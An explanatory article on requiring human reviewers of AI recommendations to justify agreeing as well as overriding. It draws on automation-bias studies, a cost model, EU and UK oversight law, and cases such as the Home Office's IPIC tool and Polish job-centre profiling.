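# Requiring reviewers to justify agreeing with an AI, rather than overriding it

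## What does it mean to put the burden on agreeing?

Many organisations now use an AI system to propose a decision on a case, which a person with authority over the case then accepts or rejects. The system might suggest a diagnosis at a hospital, refusing a loan at a lender, or a risk level for a suspect at a police force. Lawyers and researchers call this arrangement human oversight or human review. The AI's proposed decision is the recommendation, the person is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override.

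On a typical screen, the reviewer can click "Accept" to close the case or "Override" to open a text box, where they must type a reason before the case can close, as with a tool the UK Home Office uses in immigration enforcement. This requirement is a form of friction, which designers add on purpose to make a choice slower or more effortful. A few designs move the friction to accepting, or apply it equally to both choices, so that a reviewer who agrees with the AI has to show some work.

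The usual layout, which asks reviewers for reasons only when they override, has sensible origins. Overrides are unusual, and organisations document unusual events. An override also discards a decision that came with some rationale, so the reviewer has to supply a new one. Engineers want the reasons as well. In *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool that evaluates documents with a language model, reviewers flag faulty AI reasoning and explain the fault, and the system logs those explanations to improve later evaluations. Engineers would learn little from a comment like "looks right to me". None of this requires a wish to discourage overriding, but reviewers still have to write a paragraph to override when they could agree with a click.

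Sometimes the layout alone makes agreeing take less effort than overriding, even with no text box to fill in. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes commercial writing assistants that return a long list of suggested revisions and then prompt the user to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while taking only the good suggestions means evaluating each one and then acting on it. People also tend to favour quick judgments over slow ones, so uncritical acceptance takes less mental effort as well as less physical effort.

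### Accepting wrong advice, rejecting right advice

Over-reliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is a common cause of over-reliance but not the only one. Reviewers may see that a recommendation is wrong and accept it anyway because overriding it would cause them trouble. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Having to explain an override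 in a text box is a much milder deterrent of the same kind, and it can produce over-reliance even in people who have no automation bias.

Reviewers should step in when the system's output is wrong and trust it when the system works well, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call appropriate reliance in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. How often reviewers agree with the system is a poor measure of this. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They could have agreed that often because the tool was good or because they weren't paying attention.

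The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers improve decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers override 50. If they override exactly the 50 errors, every decision is right. If they override at random, they correct two or three errors on average but reverse 47 or 48 good recommendations, which leaves about 95 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as the system would have made alone. The agreement rate is 95% in both cases. A design that just makes people override more can therefore look like better scrutiny while making decisions worse, so any test of friction has to measure its effects on wrong and right recommendations separately.

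*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) examines how much damage over-reliance does among people who know about it. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

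The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 20). The share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was correct was an adjusted 18 points lower in the group given planted errors. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so the loss on the other three was presumably larger than the averages suggest.

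The trial was small and used written cases, and ChatGPT-4o is an old model by the end of 2026. The investigators planted the errors themselves, so the model's age matters less than it otherwise would. The trial tested what doctors do with wrong advice, not how often a model gives it. Better models give wrong advice less often, which helps overall, but the EDPS points out that people watching for errors also become less vigilant when errors are rare.

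Physicians in the trial over-relied on the AI even though consulting it was voluntary and overriding it required no special paperwork. Requiring the same paperwork for agreeing as for overriding would remove one cause of over-reliance, but not the one at work in this trial. The scoring also covered supporting and opposing evidence, so the physicians were already writing down something like reasons for their diagnoses, and their scores still dropped. This suggests, though only weakly, that a text box for reasons is not enough by itself. The trial had no group that could skip the reasons, and such a group might have done even worse.

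### Three ways to move the friction

Under a justification requirement for acceptance, agreement counts only when the reviewer records a reason for it. In the fully reversed version, an override needs no reason, so the design burdens agreement alone. In the evened-out version, both choices need a reason, so the design burdens both and only removes the exemption agreement had. The requirement can fail if reviewers enter a stock reason, such as "consistent with the file", which would fit any case and doesn't show that they examined this one. Lumbroso (2026) offers a useful way to tell the difference in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, an essay on supervising AI agents. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have come regardless of the content, and he wants each consequential choice to include the condition under which it would have gone otherwise. A benefits officer who writes "accept,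 because the payslips match the declared income" has given a reason that could have been false and that a colleague can check against the payslips.

A deviation threshold is a set size of gap between the reviewer's judgment and the AI's that triggers an extra step, such as a second reviewer or a written reconciliation. For example, if a loan officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, the system's estimate is 55%, and the threshold is 15 points, the case goes to a colleague. If the system's estimate were 30%, it would not. This design burdens disagreement, but whether it burdens overriding in particular depends on whether the officer can avoid the extra step by switching to the system's figure. If so, the threshold is still a penalty on overriding, only with some tolerance for small gaps. If the gap between the two original answers triggers the step regardless of what the officer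 does next, adopting the system's figure takes as much extra work as rejecting it. In both versions, agreeing from the start requires no extra step, even when the officer and the system make the same mistake.

Blind-first review hides the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. In *DOCUEVAL*, reviewers finish their own evaluation of a document before the system shows the human and AI results side by side and highlights where they differ. For each criterion, it supplies a justification, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy clauses, so that a reviewer can check a claim without repeating the whole evaluation. This puts the burden on every case, whether the reviewer ends up agreeing or overriding, so agreeing no longer saves the work of judging. But once the AI's answer appears, the reviewer may be able to switch to it with a single click, unless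 the designers require a justification or set a deviation threshold at that point. A well-known 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports blind-first review, but the organisation has to pay for a full human judgment each time and loses much of the speed it bought the AI for.

### Who has asked for reasons on both sides

Policymakers worried about empty human review well before anyone proposed making reviewers explain their agreement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents and found seven that required "meaningful" oversight. In those policies, this meant that reviewers have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. The last requirement concerns agreement, since a reviewer who depends on the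 algorithm will mostly agree with it. But it describes a state of mind, which leaves no record for an auditor to inspect.

The explicit proposal appears in works from the autumn of 2026. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook written largely around Indian law, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) list "a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement" among the remedies for automation bias. Their list also includes an independent judgment before the recommendation appears, a manageable workload, and an audit of a sample of agreements to look for rubber-stamping. They call these remedies "known", which seems too strong, because they cite several studies showing that automation bias exists but none showing that a documented reason for agreement reduces it.

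Lumbroso makes a similar proposal based on criminal sentencing in Virginia, where a risk assessment recommended some people convicted of nonviolent felonies for alternatives to prison. Judges had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the range in the state's guidelines, and the state had widened that range to include the alternatives. A judge could therefore follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why. Lumbroso argues that both the recommendation and the judge's response to it should carry a justification, whether or not the response counts as a formal departure. He cites New Jersey as a precedent, where a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state findings and conclusions whichever side wins. He acknowledges that the Virginia case does not show that written reasons would have changed any sentence, and that requiring reasons can as easily lead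 judges to rationalize a decision as to make it more carefully.

Teachers have moved faster than theorists. Tao and colleagues cite press reports of instructors in Australia who require students to keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words justifying what they did with each AI output. They also describe a writing course, studied by Alshehri and colleagues in 2026, in which students logged their reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions. The logs were one part of a larger programme, so their separate effect is unknown. To fill that gap, Tao and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on the writing requirement alone. Unlike an official deciding somebody else's benefits, students revising their own essays own the text and bear the consequences.

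All of these proposals have reviewers give reasons both for agreeing with the AI and for overriding it. None has them explain only agreement. That may be wise, because an override can also be wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't have to explain overrides can override the AI just to avoid writing an explanation.

### What EU and UK law require of reviewers

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible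 tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Article calls automation bias.

Awareness is a weak requirement, given that the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. Article 14 also does not require a written reason for either choice. A provider could put a text box under only the override button or only the accept button, and the article's wording does not distinguish between the two. A regulator might argue that the first layout makes overriding harder than effective oversight allows, but that would be an interpretation.

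The Article does burden agreement in one case, remote biometric identification, which covers systems that recognise people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Discarding a match requires no such confirmation. This makes agreeing harder than overriding, the reverse of the usual interface, although the rule requires a second person's check and not a reason. A wide exception lets EU or national law lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever it considers two-person verification disproportionate, and a false match in those areas can do a great deal of harm.

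None of this is binding yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the wording of Article 14. It is also unsettled what will count as compliance. A position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works in practice. Any text box for justifications would satisfy a checklist, and only the experiments would show whether reviewers fill it with boilerplate.

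The EDPS paper goes into more practical detail, but says it offers no legal interpretation. It asks for oversight that improves the quality of decisions rather than a symbolic gesture, and recommends that where reviewers rely heavily on a system, the organisation should treat that system as if it were deciding alone. Yet its passage on training follows the familiar arrangement, noting that operators might have to give feedback or an explanation when they reject an output, but not suggesting the same when they accept one. The next sentence offers blind-first review as an alternative for work that is not time-sensitive. The paper does not mention that requiring explanations only for rejections makes overriding more work, even though it warns that operators hold back from overrides for fear of the consequences.

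Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, since 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection regulation have replaced a general ban on wholly automated significant decisions with permission subject to safeguards. A decision counts as wholly automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must therefore provide the safeguards to the person affected if the reviewer only clicks to agree, but not if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful, because the decision then falls outside these provisions.

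The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its draft interpretation of the new rules on 31 March 2026, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expected the final version that summer. Chambers, a legal publisher, summarises the standard as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. Like Article 14, the standard is mostly about the power to override the AI. The statutory definition doesn't require a written reason for either agreeing or overriding.

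It does, however, give organisations an incentive to record why reviewers agreed. An organisation that wants to prove meaningful involvement needs evidence from those cases, and it has none if it records reasons only for overrides. At the Spanish police's agreement rate, 95 of every 100 cases would have nothing on file except a click. In Britain, the ICO (2026) impact assessment that accompanies the draft guidance cites evidence that organisations apply the standard inconsistently. After talking to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, the regulator also found, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, that employers often rely on the tools with no effective human oversight.

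## How could moving the paperwork change what a reviewer does?

An organisation that puts a text box under "Accept" wants reviewers to look harder before they agree. But reviewers could also start overriding without looking, or type something meaningless and carry on as before. A small model shows when reviewers would choose each response. It assumes that they minimise their own effort and losses, and it measures both in minutes, so a loss of 10 is one the reviewer would give up ten minutes to avoid. All the numbers are illustrative.

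- q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, as the reviewer sees it.
- L is the reviewer's loss from accepting a wrong recommendation.
- M is the reviewer's loss from overriding a right one.
- a and o are the paperwork costs of agreeing and of overriding.
- c is the cost of a check that reveals whether the recommendation is right.

### Agree, override or check

Suppose a reviewer doesn't check the AI's recommendation and thinks it has probability q of being wrong. Agreeing takes a + qL minutes on average, where a is the time spent on paperwork and L is the time lost by accepting a wrong recommendation. Overriding takes o + (1 − q)M, where o is the time spent on paperwork and M is the time lost by rejecting a correct one. Agreeing takes no more time than overriding when q is at most (M + o − a)/(L + M). Suppose L and M are both 10 minutes and a written reason takes 5. If only overriding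 needs a reason, the cutoff is 15/20, or 0.75, so the reviewer will accept some recommendations they think are probably wrong. The cutoff is 0.50 if both choices need a reason, and 0.25 if only agreeing does.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) derives the same cutoff for a judge or doctor who faces a fixed penalty for departing from an algorithm's advice. It shows that larger penalties waste whatever the person knows and the algorithm doesn't. In some settings, the person makes worse decisions than they would have with no advice.

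A reviewer who checks the AI's recommendation spends effort c on checking, then does the paperwork for whichever choice turns out to be right, which takes a for agreeing or o for overriding. If the AI is wrong with probability q, the expected total is c + (1 − q)a + qo. Checking is better than unchecked agreement when c is below q(L + a − o), where L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation. Without paperwork, the limit is qL, the expected loss from accepting blindly. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, reach the equivalent rule for shoppers deciding whether to verify a platform's product recommendation.

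| Who writes a five-minute reason | Agrees unchecked when q is at most | Longest check worth making at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who override | 0.75 | 0.5 minutes |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 1.0 minutes |
| Only those who agree | 0.25 | 1.5 minutes |

Reviewers usually have to justify overriding the AI, so one who checks and finds an error must spend five minutes writing, which makes checking less attractive. When only agreement needs a reason, a reviewer who finds an error doesn't have to write one.

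Only the difference between a and o matters in these formulas, so asking everyone for a reason has the same effect as asking nobody, except that it takes 83 hours of writing per 1,000 cases. An organisation that only wanted to stop penalising overrides could delete the override box, though its engineers would lose the feedback. Asking everyone is worth those hours only if writing a reason does something besides changing the effort each choice takes, such as making reviewers notice what they would have missed.

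The differences in checking time are also small. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts pulling fields out of documents, where checking an output takes much less work than producing it, with judgement-heavy work, where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. A reviewer who could confirm an invoice total in 75 seconds would do it only under the third layout, and one who needs half an hour to reread a case file wouldn't do it under any of them. Better AI shrinks the limits further, to 3, 6 and 9 seconds at q = 0.01.

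Making the acceptance form longer helps only up to a point, because checking also has to be better for the reviewer than overriding blindly. That requires c to be below (1 − q)(M + o − a), a limit that falls as agreeing takes longer. With q at 0.1 and both losses at 10, the two limits meet when agreeing takes 8 minutes longer than overriding, and the longest worthwhile check is then 1.8 minutes. In general, the longest check that paperwork can make worthwhile for this reviewer is q(1 − q)(L + M). Adding more paperwork past that point makes blind overriding better than a check of that length.

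The requirement has a perverse effect when reviewers lose little by wrongly overriding the AI. If L stays at 10 and q at 0.1, but M falls to 3 and only agreement requires a five-minute reason, a reviewer who doesn't check loses an average of 2.7 minutes by overriding and 6 by agreeing. Even a check that took no time wouldn't help, since a reviewer who knew the recommendation was right would still lose less by overriding it (3 minutes) than by explaining their agreement (5). In every 1,000 recommendations, this reviewer would reject 900 right ones along with the 100 wrong ones. M could plausibly be that low where somebody else bears the consequences, such as an applicant who has to send in more documents.

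The usual layout has the opposite problem. If L is below 5, a reviewer who knows the recommendation is wrong will accept it anyway to avoid the form. L is what the reviewer personally stands to lose, which may be far less than the harm the error causes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming AI-written code as rational, even for a reviewer who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

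### What boilerplate does to the numbers

So far, giving a reason has taken five minutes whether or not the reviewer looked at the case. But a reviewer who keeps "consistent with the file" ready to paste can agree in about six seconds, so a drops from 5 to 0.1. If only agreement needs a reason, the cutoff then returns to almost 0.50 and the longest worthwhile check to about one minute, as with no paperwork.

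The evened-out design can fail more badly. If supervisors read the reasons for overrides but ignore the reasons for agreement, overriding still takes five minutes and agreeing takes six seconds. The cutoff is then about 0.75 and the longest check about half a minute. This recreates the layout the organisation was trying to replace, except that reviewers have an extra box to fill in.

The value of a stays high only if somebody rejects stock reasons, or if the form asks for something that a reviewer can't honestly supply without opening the file, such as which payslip supports an acceptance. A reviewer who wants to agree without checking then has to make something up. The model can't show how often reviewers fall back on boilerplate, which has to be measured.

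### Stricter or sharper?

If reviewers catch more errors when they have to justify agreeing with the AI instead of overriding it, they may have become better at spotting bad recommendations, or they may just be rejecting more recommendations, good and bad. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence, separates these explanations. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells one kind of case from another, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before giving one answer instead of the other.

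*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to people taking advice from an AI, using ten pooled datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. By the standard formula, those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong. The rates also show a strong general tendency to reject the advice.

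That tendency counts against requiring reviewers to justify agreement. The AI was right in about 62% of those disagreements, so q was about 0.38. At that q, with equal losses and equal paperwork, a reviewer in the cost model would switch to the AI's answer. If only agreement required a reason that took five minutes to give, the reviewer would keep their own answer, which the people in these datasets already did too often. However, those people had all formed their own view, which many reviewers at work never do.

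The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for people checking AI output. (They are developing a commercial test of AI skills, but the formula is much older than their test.) With the paperwork added to the costs, a reviewer should override when the evidence is more than

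(1 − q)/q × (M + o − a)/(L + a − o)

times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. At q = 0.1, with both losses at 10, the ratio is 27 if only overriding needs a reason, 9 if both choices do, and 3 if only agreeing does.

The next table applies those ratios to two reviewers who glance at each case and never run the full check. One has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. Each sees 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

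| Who writes a reason | d′ = 1: errors caught / right ones overridden | d′ = 2: errors caught / right ones overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who override | 0 / 0 | 26 / 4 |
| Everyone | 4 / 3 | 46 / 16 |
| Only those who agree | 27 / 49 | 67 / 55 |

When reviewers must justify agreeing instead of overriding, the weaker reviewer goes from catching no errors to catching 27. But this reviewer also reverses 49 correct recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 122. The sharper reviewer catches almost as many errors when only overriding requires a reason, and reverses only four correct recommendations. Changing which choice takes more effort can't by itself make the weaker reviewer as accurate as the sharper one. The paperwork has to make a longer check worthwhile or get the reviewer to think while writing.

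For both reviewers, requiring a reason for both agreeing and overriding produces the fewest wrong decisions. This assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad for the organisation, and equally bad for the reviewer. If passing an error harms the organisation three times as much as a wrongful override, but reviewers mind the two equally, the right ratio is 3, which is what burdening only agreement produces. The case for full reversal is therefore strongest where reviewers care less about missed errors than their employer does. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point in the other direction, that a burden on departing from advice can improve decisions when the person's priorities were already out of line.

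All of this assumes that incentives change the criterion but not sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models judging whether texts were AI-written. It varied the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to move both ways, while sensitivity shifted reliably in three of them. People may respond differently, especially if explaining a choice makes them reread the case.

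*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured both quantities in 290 participants across five designs, ranging from no AI help to recommendations with explanations, but none required a written reason. Discrimination seems hard to improve. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. They found that an intervention helped in seven, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six.

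### Do people weigh effort like this?

Experiments support the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. Researchers had mostly attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. The team ran five studies in which a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, after a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one.

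When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more of its errors as the mazes got harder. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall. Highlighting the route made no notable difference in small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, where tracing the route was much less work than solving the maze. Paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the model, the highlighted route lowers c and the higher payment raises L, and both had the predicted effect.

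*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar result from newer experiments. Money at stake made people more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy when they had no advice. Even with money at stake, AI advice still made people much less willing to say that they didn't know.

These experiments support the parts of the model about c and L. None of them imposed a burden on people for agreeing or overriding, so the effects of a and o are a fairly natural extrapolation. Five minutes of typing is a burden like any other, but solving mazes for small payments is very different from deciding asylum claims.

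Research on defaults bears a little more directly on agreeing with and overriding an AI. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) repeats two well-known experiments. In one, people enrolled as organ donors by default were more likely to stay enrolled than others were to sign up. The other found the same pattern for green energy suppliers.

Accepting a default can also save the effort of evaluating the options. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes a game in which players spend points to reveal what baskets of prizes are worth. In some rounds, they can first accept a default basket, chosen because it holds the most prizes, and skip the search. Similarly, a reviewer can accept an AI's recommendation without examining the case.

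Defaults may also work through loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if people treat the recommendation as their reference point, wrongly overriding it hurts more than wrongly agreeing with it. Suppose it hurts twice as much, so that M is 20. The cutoff is then 0.67 even with equal paperwork, and requiring the five minutes of paperwork only for agreement brings it back to 0.50. Some extra paperwork for agreement might therefore only offset the default's effect.

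### What the model leaves out

Checks can miss errors, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the chance r that an error remains after review. With equal paperwork, checking is then worthwhile only if c is below (q − r)L. If r is 0.04, the one-minute limit at q = 0.1 falls to 36 seconds.

Reviewers can also be wrong about q. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check figures in AI-drafted briefs. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the actual rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The reviewer was a model with explicit costs in its prompt, so this is little direct evidence about people, but it shows that a mistaken belief can affect checking much more than a few minutes of paperwork does.

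In the model, a recommendation is either right or wrong, but many decisions involve more than two possibilities. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that when people choose how much more to find out after getting AI advice, the advice never lowers the average quality of their decisions if there are only two possible states of the world, but can if there are three. Their example is a treatment that helps severe patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to stop testing when further tests would have improved the choice of treatment.

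The model also leaves out fatigue, treating every case as if it were the first of the day. A reviewer who writes for five minutes on each of 40 cases spends three hours and twenty minutes writing, which leaves less time and attention for checking. Gaube and colleagues list lapses of attention and motivation among the reasons overseers miss warning signs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may default to a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. A justification requirement could therefore raise both c and the reward for checking.

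Because the model keeps M fixed, it also leaves out blame. A text box adds work to every override, whereas a reviewer is blamed only when an override goes wrong, and how much depends on the direction of the mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails someone against advice may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. A judge who releases someone against advice has no such protection, and evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges take this into account. If blame raises M to 60 minutes while L stays at 10, the cutoff is 0.93 when only overriding needs a reason and still 0.79 when only agreeing does.

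## What happens when overriding is the costly choice?

Reviewers in immigration enforcement, job centres, courts and health insurance have worked with systems where overriding could mean paperwork, blame or losing their job. Most of the tools simply applied fixed rules or added up points, so these cases are better evidence of how people respond to a burden on overriding than of how they respond to modern AI.

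### The Home Office's menu of reasons

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool searches case records for people who may be liable to removal from the country and recommends what enforcement staff should do next. The Home Office has told inspectors that the tool's recommendations to reporting centres cover voluntary departure, emergency travel documents and detaining people when they come in to report. The tool applies fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

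Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from redacted training manuals, which Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) examines in detail. The document is a legal complaint by a London campaign group, so its conclusions are those of an advocate, but the screens and instructions it describes come from the Home Office.

A caseworker can accept a recommendation without explanation, but has to choose a reason from a menu to reject it or put it on hold. The rejection menu is headed "why do you want to reject this case", and the Home Office has redacted every option except "reason not listed". The caseworker can also add a comment when rejecting, but this is optional, so rejecting seems to require no typing. According to the manuals, the reasons help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data.

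Choosing from a menu takes seconds. With both losses at ten minutes, as in the cost model, adding six seconds to an override raises the cutoff for unchecked agreement only from 0.50 to 0.505. The follow-up work could matter more. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation also has to update other Home Office databases so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. But accepting also creates work, because nothing happens until staff enter the action in the main casework system, according to the Home Office's evidence in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom-of-information dispute. It isn't clear which choice takes longer overall.

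Under several sets of rules, including those for preparing removals and for tracing people who have absconded, staff also have 5 days to change an acceptance but 20 to change a rejection. Privacy International argues that this discourages scrutiny. The difference probably has little effect on a caseworker's first decision, but it leaves less time to correct a wrong acceptance, which is the mistake that can get somebody detained. The limits may differ simply because accepted cases have to move on and rejected ones can wait.

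The Home Office's evaluation of the IPIC pilot noted a higher acceptance rate than under the previous process. That fits Privacy International's worry about rubber-stamping, but it would also happen if IPIC picked more suitable cases. The evaluation also found that staff who rejected a recommendation chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it proposed changing the menu of reasons. The requirement to explain overrides was therefore working poorly even as a source of data for engineers.

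A second Home Office tool made it harder for caseworkers to stop tracking people on immigration bail. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool advised on people who wore GPS ankle tags. It could recommend keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner, but it couldn't recommend ending tracking. It also didn't generate a form for that outcome, so a caseworker who thought the tracking was unjustified had no template to fill in. Quality checkers could send back a decision to switch someone to the handheld device, but when a caseworker kept the ankle tag, they only sent a report with feedback.

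Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used this tool in every case, staff carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews. They kept the ankle tag in 1,542, moved 210 people to a handheld device and ended tracking in 16, or 0.9%. The figures don't include what the tool recommended, so we can't use them to calculate how often staff overrode it. The Home Office says it dropped the tool that August because there was too little evidence of efficiency gains, although a letter it sent in May 2024 refers to a recommendation from an automated support tool.

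### The complaint and the Home Office's defence

In a complaint filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, Privacy International argues that the Home Office has no good reason to make reviewers explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, when accepting is the decision likely to hurt somebody. It says this design encourages rubber-stamping, especially while the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog, and that the human review may be too superficial to count in law. According to its summary of the case, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with data protection law.

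The Home Office made its main public defence before the complaint, in the freedom-of-information case that the ICO decided in November 2024. The department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The ICO accepted this description of the tool, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents, and it treated arguments about data protection law as largely separate.

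A few weeks before that ruling, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* referred to "punishing targets and casework backlogs". Both sides could be right, because a target for the number of cases processed would push staff towards whichever choice was quicker without being a target for acceptances.

Encouraging staff to reject recommendations also does little without guidance on when to reject them. Under the manuals, staff should accept only appropriate recommendations and consult the case databases, but according to Privacy International, they aren't told which information to examine or how to weigh it. A lawful decision to detain someone involves weighing their vulnerabilities, the risk they pose and how soon the Home Office could remove them. Lawyers at Duncan Lewis, a firm that represents migrants, searched their clients' files for mentions of IPIC. The rejections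 they found involved clear-cut obstacles, such as a missing travel document, which Privacy International takes as a sign of superficial review. This is weak evidence, since one firm's clients aren't a random sample and clear-cut obstacles may be the most common reason to reject.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the complaint. No public ruling seems to have followed. The Home Office apparently hasn't abandoned the tool. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report that the Open Rights Group published in October, lists IPIC among the immigration tools on trial or in use.

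The ICO did reprimand the Home Office on 25 November 2026, but over a different system, Helios, which holds border watch lists. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a system in which correcting the computer was much harder than picking a reason from a menu. Before Helios, a dedicated team fixed wrong records in real time. When Helios went live in October 2024, staff had no dedicated way to report a wrong record and were told to leave personal information out of any report they did make. This made it virtually impossible to supply the information needed to correct a record.

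In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. The Home Office admitted that others may have reported nothing because they didn't know how. Helios involved faulty data rather than recommendations, but it shows how easily a burdensome correction process can hide errors. Anyone who counted completed corrections would have concluded that the records had become more accurate.

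### Polish job centres

Overrides can be rare even when no paperwork discourages them. Poland's profiling system for job centres scored each unemployed person on 24 data points, eight from registration and the rest from a computer-based interview, and used the score to assign one of three profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that about two-thirds were assigned the second profile, which received the most resources. Around 30% were assigned the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice the centres offered them little.

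Early statistics from Poland indicate that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to a lack of time to consider decisions in detail, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. It mentions no requirement to give a reason, so the figure is evidence about workload and blame, and it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that written justifications suppress overrides.

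Clerks also went along with a tool that many of their offices disliked. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. An auditor who saw only the override rate would have guessed that staff trusted the tool.

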